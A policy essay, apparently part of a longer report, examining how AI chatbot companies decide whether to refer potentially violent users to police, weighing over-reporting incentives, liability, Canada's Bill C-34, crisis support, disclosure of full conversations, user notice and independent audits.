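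American state chatbot laws mostly address harm to the user. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a Virginia legislative commission, counts 16 states that passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, most of them aimed at problems such as self-harm, dependence and delusions. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) covers twelve laws on chatbots that simulate a relationship. All twelve require a protocol for suicidal users, but only Connecticut's and Rhode Island's extend it to threats against other people.

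### How lawsuits shape the mistakes

A company that misses an attacker can expect to be sued. Florida's attorney general and families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have sued OpenAI over violent users it failed to stop. NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (September 2026) mentions a California suit alleging that OpenAI should have alerted the police to warning signs in a user's chats.

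Officials are adding to the pressure on AI companies. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety while it was preparing to go public, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Associated Press, 2026). On December 3, a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards (Associated Press, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026).

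The law firm Edelson has sued OpenAI over several deaths. On a page seeking clients from Tumbler Ridge, it asks whether the company weighed the risk of not reporting or "only the risk of over-reporting" (Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*). That is a fair question about June 2025, but lawsuits like Edelson's could push companies to report too much, because hardly anyone will sue them for doing so.

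Even a user who learns of a wrongful referral would struggle to sue. The emergency exception protects a company that acted in good faith, and many states also protect honest reports to the police from defamation claims. A court would probably award far less for a frightening police visit than for the death of a child, so few lawyers would take the case.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a missed attacker costs a company $10 million in damages and legal fees, while a wrongful referral costs it $1,000 in staff time. By the C/(B+C) rule, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 0.01% chance of attacking. Someone who would accept ten wrongful visits for each correct one has a threshold of about 9%. The company would have the same threshold only if each wrongful referral cost it $1 million.

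### Crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts studied the same incentive in banking in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank examines a transaction, judges how suspicious it is, and decides whether to report it. The government can't see everything behind the bank's judgment and can investigate only some reports. If the bank fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, the government fines the bank.

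A moderate fine gives the bank a reason to look carefully and report the worst cases. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions that are less suspicious. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, which doesn't help the government choose what to investigate. The bank then has no reason to look carefully, since it will file a report whatever it finds.

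The earlier worked example can show the effect on chatbot referrals. Suppose the police have time to investigate only 1,000 referrals properly and can't tell from the paperwork which are the most serious. A careful company refers only the 756 people its investigators still consider dangerous. A company that fears lawsuits skips the investigation and refers all 9,720 people left after human review.

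| | Careful company | Fearful company |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 756 | 9,720 |
| Attackers among them | 576 | 720 |
| Referrals the police investigate | 756 | 1,000 |
| Attackers the police reach | 576 | about 74 |
| Harmless people the police investigate | 180 | about 926 |

The fearful company reports 144 more attackers, but the police reach about 500 fewer. The loss would be smaller if the police could sort the referrals themselves, so a company should at least state how serious it thinks each one is. But heavy penalties would give it a reason to call every case serious.

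Takáts found that American data fitted the model. When fines rose, banks filed more reports, but the authorities caught fewer money launderers. Other changes in those years could explain some of this. There is also no sign that AI companies report so much that more reports would mean fewer offenders caught, since OpenAI makes a few hundred referrals a quarter while American financial firms file millions of reports a year. An AI company also has a reason to hold back, because customers may leave if they think it reports people carelessly.

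Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. Charging a company to warn the police about a possible murder would be hard to defend in public. Requiring a written explanation for each referral would work like a small fee, because it takes staff time and makes bulk referrals harder. A legislature could also protect a company from damages if the company followed a sound procedure but missed an attacker, though the victims' families would then lose a route to compensation.

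Liability can also lead a company to monitor less. If it is responsible only for dangers it knows about, its cheapest option may be to detect fewer of them. Lior recognizes this risk but expects courts to reject willful blindness as a defense, given the clear evidence that serious harm occurs. That might deter a company from switching off its monitoring after a lawsuit, but willful blindness would be harder to prove against one that quietly hires too few reviewers.

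### Duties, discretion and privacy

Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn that would begin only after software had flagged a user and a person had reviewed the case. This would prevent the law from turning every automated flag into a police report. But it would also make reading a flagged chat legally risky, because a company whose staff never opened the chat would have no duty to warn. The duty would work better alongside a separate requirement to review serious flags.

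One of Lior's examples is Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself in October 2025. His father's lawsuit alleges that Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. The 38 flags are strong evidence only if few harmless accounts get as many. Software that misreads a novelist's first violent chapter will probably misread later ones too, so a harmless account could also collect many flags. The allegation that Gavalas uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying is more informative, because a reviewer who opened the account could have seen both.

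The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted rules like Tarasoff for therapists, and found that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, or patients may have stopped confiding in them. Homicide rates have many causes and this is only one study, but it gives reason to doubt that a duty to warn always saves lives.

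Since the Tumbler Ridge killings, Canadian officials have pressed for earlier reports to the police. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed C-34 but considered it weaker than the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). A lower threshold might have given police the attacker's name eight months before the killings. In the earlier example, however, looser criteria produced additional referrals of which five in six were wrong. The case for a lower threshold is therefore much stronger if the first response is a conversation with a trained person than if it is an armed visit.

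The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarizes a middle course proposed by New York University's Center on Tech Policy. (988 is the US crisis line and 911 the emergency number.) Companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities after human review. They would have discretion over material that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct users in crisis to 988. Each company would have to publish a violence escalation policy and would be held accountable for following it in good faith, but would have no general duty to monitor users.

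This framework deals with the crying-wolf problem better than a simple duty to warn, because a company that follows its policy has less reason to refer people just to protect itself. Its weakness is the word "specific", since only about one in five of the mass shooters studied by Peterson and colleagues had told anyone specifically about a shooting beforehand. The word "imminent" would also have excluded the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025. Companies would handle such cases at their own discretion, and a company could publish a policy that commits it to very little, although publication would at least let outsiders see that and object.

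Civil liberties groups worry that even the Canadian bill goes too far. In *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues that companies would have to monitor every chat to find the ones they must interrupt. Because the duties are vague and fines can reach 3% of global revenue, he expects companies to send false positives to the police to be safe. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association says platforms keen to avoid fines could also suppress controversial but lawful expression (Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026)).

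The law firm Osler apparently reads the bill as creating no duty to search proactively for harmful content (Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*). Neilson still has a point about the duty to interrupt, since a company can't tell which chats to interrupt without checking them all. But a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, so whether the company checks chats matters less than what it keeps and who sees it.

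The bill would require a company to direct the user to a crisis service, not to send the service the user's chat, so Neilson is less convincing when he suggests that the service could be the police. His worry about incentives is stronger, because regulations could later add duties that the bill doesn't contain. The Department of Justice Canada's analysis, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill engages.

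### Crisis support before the police

Offering help first does little harm if the user is not dangerous. It could also reach people whose threats are a cry for help, which is how Peterson and colleagues interpreted much leakage. But a company might offer help and do nothing more. Someone who has bought a gun and chosen a date can ignore the offer, so in an imminent case the company should call the police at the same time.

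A California bill, AB 1988, would require chatbots to respond to credible signs that a user intends to harm anyone. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) described it in April, the chatbot would respond to the first sign with a warning and a link to 988. After a second sign within 72 hours, it would stop answering until a human moderator had reviewed the messages and recorded a reason for the next step. The company could end the pause, close the account or notify the authorities, but it could not describe the pause as a punishment.

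This gives a harmless user a chance to explain before anything serious happens, but it takes a lot of work. In the earlier example, software wrongly flags 900,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. If one in ten of them triggered a second flag within 72 hours, moderators would have 90,000 pauses to review. At five minutes each, that is 7,500 hours of reading, or a week's work for nearly 190 people. The users would be locked out until a moderator reviewed their case.

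Crisis lines would also have more work. If 1% of those 900,000 people contacted one, that would add 9,000 conversations, mostly with people who didn't need help. This would harm suicidal callers who had to wait longer.

Liability could make this worse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* says that California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington allow individuals to sue under their crisis-detection laws. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that chatbots will respond to any hint of distress by giving hotline numbers or ending the conversation. This prediction is plausible, though it is an argument rather than a finding. Users who see the same message after every gloomy remark will probably learn to ignore it.

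The Express Tribune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already hired ThroughLine, a startup, to redirect users at risk of self-harm or domestic violence, and that ThroughLine was exploring a similar service for violent extremism. The startup was discussing guidance with the Christchurch Call, an initiative that began after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. Nobody knows yet whether people drawn to violence would accept the help.

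The best evidence for sending someone other than the police comes from emergency calls. Since 2020, Denver has sent a mental health specialist and a paramedic to some calls about distress or minor disorder. Dee and Pyne (2022) found that reports of the less serious crimes the programme targeted fell by about a third where it operated. Because the programme doesn't handle violent situations, this evidence supports a similar response to a rambling, frightened user, but not to someone who has named a victim and bought a rifle.

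### Better reviewers and a specialist body

Training reviewers in threat assessment could reduce both wrongful reports and missed threats, because it would teach them to look for preparation and give less weight to frightening language. The randomized trial in Virginia schools found gentler responses to threats, but couldn't show whether the schools identified dangerous students more accurately. Training also can't supply facts missing from a chat, such as whether the user owns a gun.

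Trained people with access to more facts make mistakes too. Specialist officers assessed all three of Axel Rudakubana's referrals and closed them. A company should therefore mix realistic test cases with known answers into its reviewers' work, without telling them which are tests. It could then measure how many dangerous cases reviewers dismiss and how many harmless ones they escalate.

A specialist body between the companies and the police could supply some of the missing facts. Britain has one for people who threaten or pursue royals and politicians, the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which employs police officers alongside psychiatrists and nurses. James, Farnham and colleagues (2010) examined 100 people whom the centre had rated a moderate or high concern. They reported that 86 had a psychotic illness, that 57 later went into hospital, and that the centre lowered its rating to low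 concern in 80% of cases.

Those results are encouraging, but the centre rated its own work, and there was no comparison group to show how many people would have calmed down anyway. These people had also attracted attention through their conduct towards a public figure, while a chatbot user may have done nothing outside the chat. A wrongful referral to such a body could still cause serious harm, including involuntary hospitalisation.

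The body would have to respond quickly at all hours, because a delay could let an attack happen. In most countries, one company's referrals would be too few to justify a team, so companies would need to share one. In the United States, Congress would also have to decide whether the body was public or private. The emergency exception doesn't cover disclosure to a private organization. A public one would be subject to the Fourth Amendment, and a federal appeals court ruled in United States v. Ackerman (2016) that even the nonprofit clearinghouse for child abuse images was a governmental entity.

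### Sending the whole conversation

In the Florida and Brazilian cases described earlier, investigators reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. In San Francisco, Anthropic refused to show officers the messages at all. Sending police both sides of the conversation would help them tell fiction, jokes and role-play from a serious plan. Few other measures could reduce both false alarms and missed threats with so few drawbacks. No experiment has measured the benefit, but researchers could easily run one by giving officers the same cases with and without the replies and comparing their judgments.

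The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a user's account may include medical questions, a friend's secrets and a year of unrelated work. The American emergency exception covers only messages that relate to the emergency, so "the whole conversation" can't include everything in the account. If staff read ten messages and the company sends 500, the police may also need a warrant to read the other 490 in places that follow Wilson.

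A reasonable rule would require a report to include both sides of the exchanges the reviewer relied on, along with anything the reviewer found that weakened the suspicion. For the dismissed warehouse worker in the earlier example, that would include his request for help with a résumé. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defendant, but an AI company has no similar duty towards a user it reports.

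### Notice and appeal

A referred user usually has no chance to correct a mistake, because no one tells them about the referral. Telling them immediately would be dangerous, since an attacker might destroy evidence or act sooner. C-34 would forbid social media companies from mentioning a police report when they notify a user that they have acted on content, though its chatbot provisions contain no such ban.

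Notifying users later is more practical. American law generally requires the authorities to tell people about a wiretap within 90 days of its end, unless a judge agrees to a delay. A similar rule could require a company to notify a referred user after a few months unless the police objected for a stated reason. This would be too late to prevent a wrongful visit, but people could then ask the company and the police to correct their records, and researchers could learn about some of the wrongful referrals that now stay hidden. The drawbacks are that some harmless people would be upset to learn that a company had reported them, and that some dangerous people would find out what had led to their referral.

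Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in half a year, which suggests that appeals correct some mistakes. But appeals can also create false negatives. According to the Jane Doe lawsuit, a reviewer gave a stalker his account back. A second reviewer should therefore check any weapons-related appeal, with access to warnings from people outside the chat as well as the user's explanation.

Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends deadlines for responding to users' reports of harmful answers, with human review of high-risk complaints. The same deadlines would make sense for people who say a company banned them by mistake, because speed matters to those who depend on their accounts.

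### Published outcomes and outside audits

C-34 would make companies disclose far more than they do now. Each chatbot company would have to publish any criteria it has for notifying the police, how many notifications it made and which agencies received them. The published version would have to leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about it that could prejudice an investigation. But the bill doesn't require companies to publish what the police found, which is the most important information for assessing wrongful reports.

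A company can't publish that figure unless the police tell it what they found. Governments could require police forces to return a short form for each referral, recording whether they found a weapon, contact with the target or another sign of preparation, and whether they closed the case. Britain's Prevent statistics show that a government can collect outcomes on thousands of sensitive cases, although half of those records lacked the person's ethnicity.

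Figures by language and country could show whether the police dismissed referrals of people from some groups more often than others. But a few hundred referrals a quarter, split among dozens of countries and languages, would leave many groups with only one or two people, whom neighbors or reporters might identify. It would be safer to publish annual figures for larger regions and give the details only to an auditor. Publication could also tempt a company to refer only the most obvious cases, which would improve its precision but cause it to miss more attackers.

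An outside auditor could look for both errors. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting, and concluded from the history of social media that voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective. California's SB 1119 would require yearly independent child-safety audits, reported confidentially to the attorney general (California Legislature). Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to show an auditor its mistakes, but the public then has to trust the attorney general to act on them.

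The Canadian bill would let accredited researchers obtain company data for approved projects, but it would bar companies from giving them any information about the circumstances of a police notification. Researchers could therefore study flags but not judge whether particular referrals were justified. Parliament could fix this by letting an auditor with security clearance examine closed cases.

Auditors can use harmless test messages to measure false alarms, overall and by group, fairly cheaply. Missed attackers are much harder to find. In the worked example, reviewers dismiss about 891,000 flagged users, of whom 180 are attackers. An auditor who read 1,000 of those dismissals at random would most likely find no attackers, and might wrongly conclude that the reviewers had missed nobody. To test whether reviewers miss attackers, the auditor would have to insert invented attack plans into the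 real queue. The plans would have to be realistic enough to fool the reviewers, and the auditor would have to remove them before anyone called the police.
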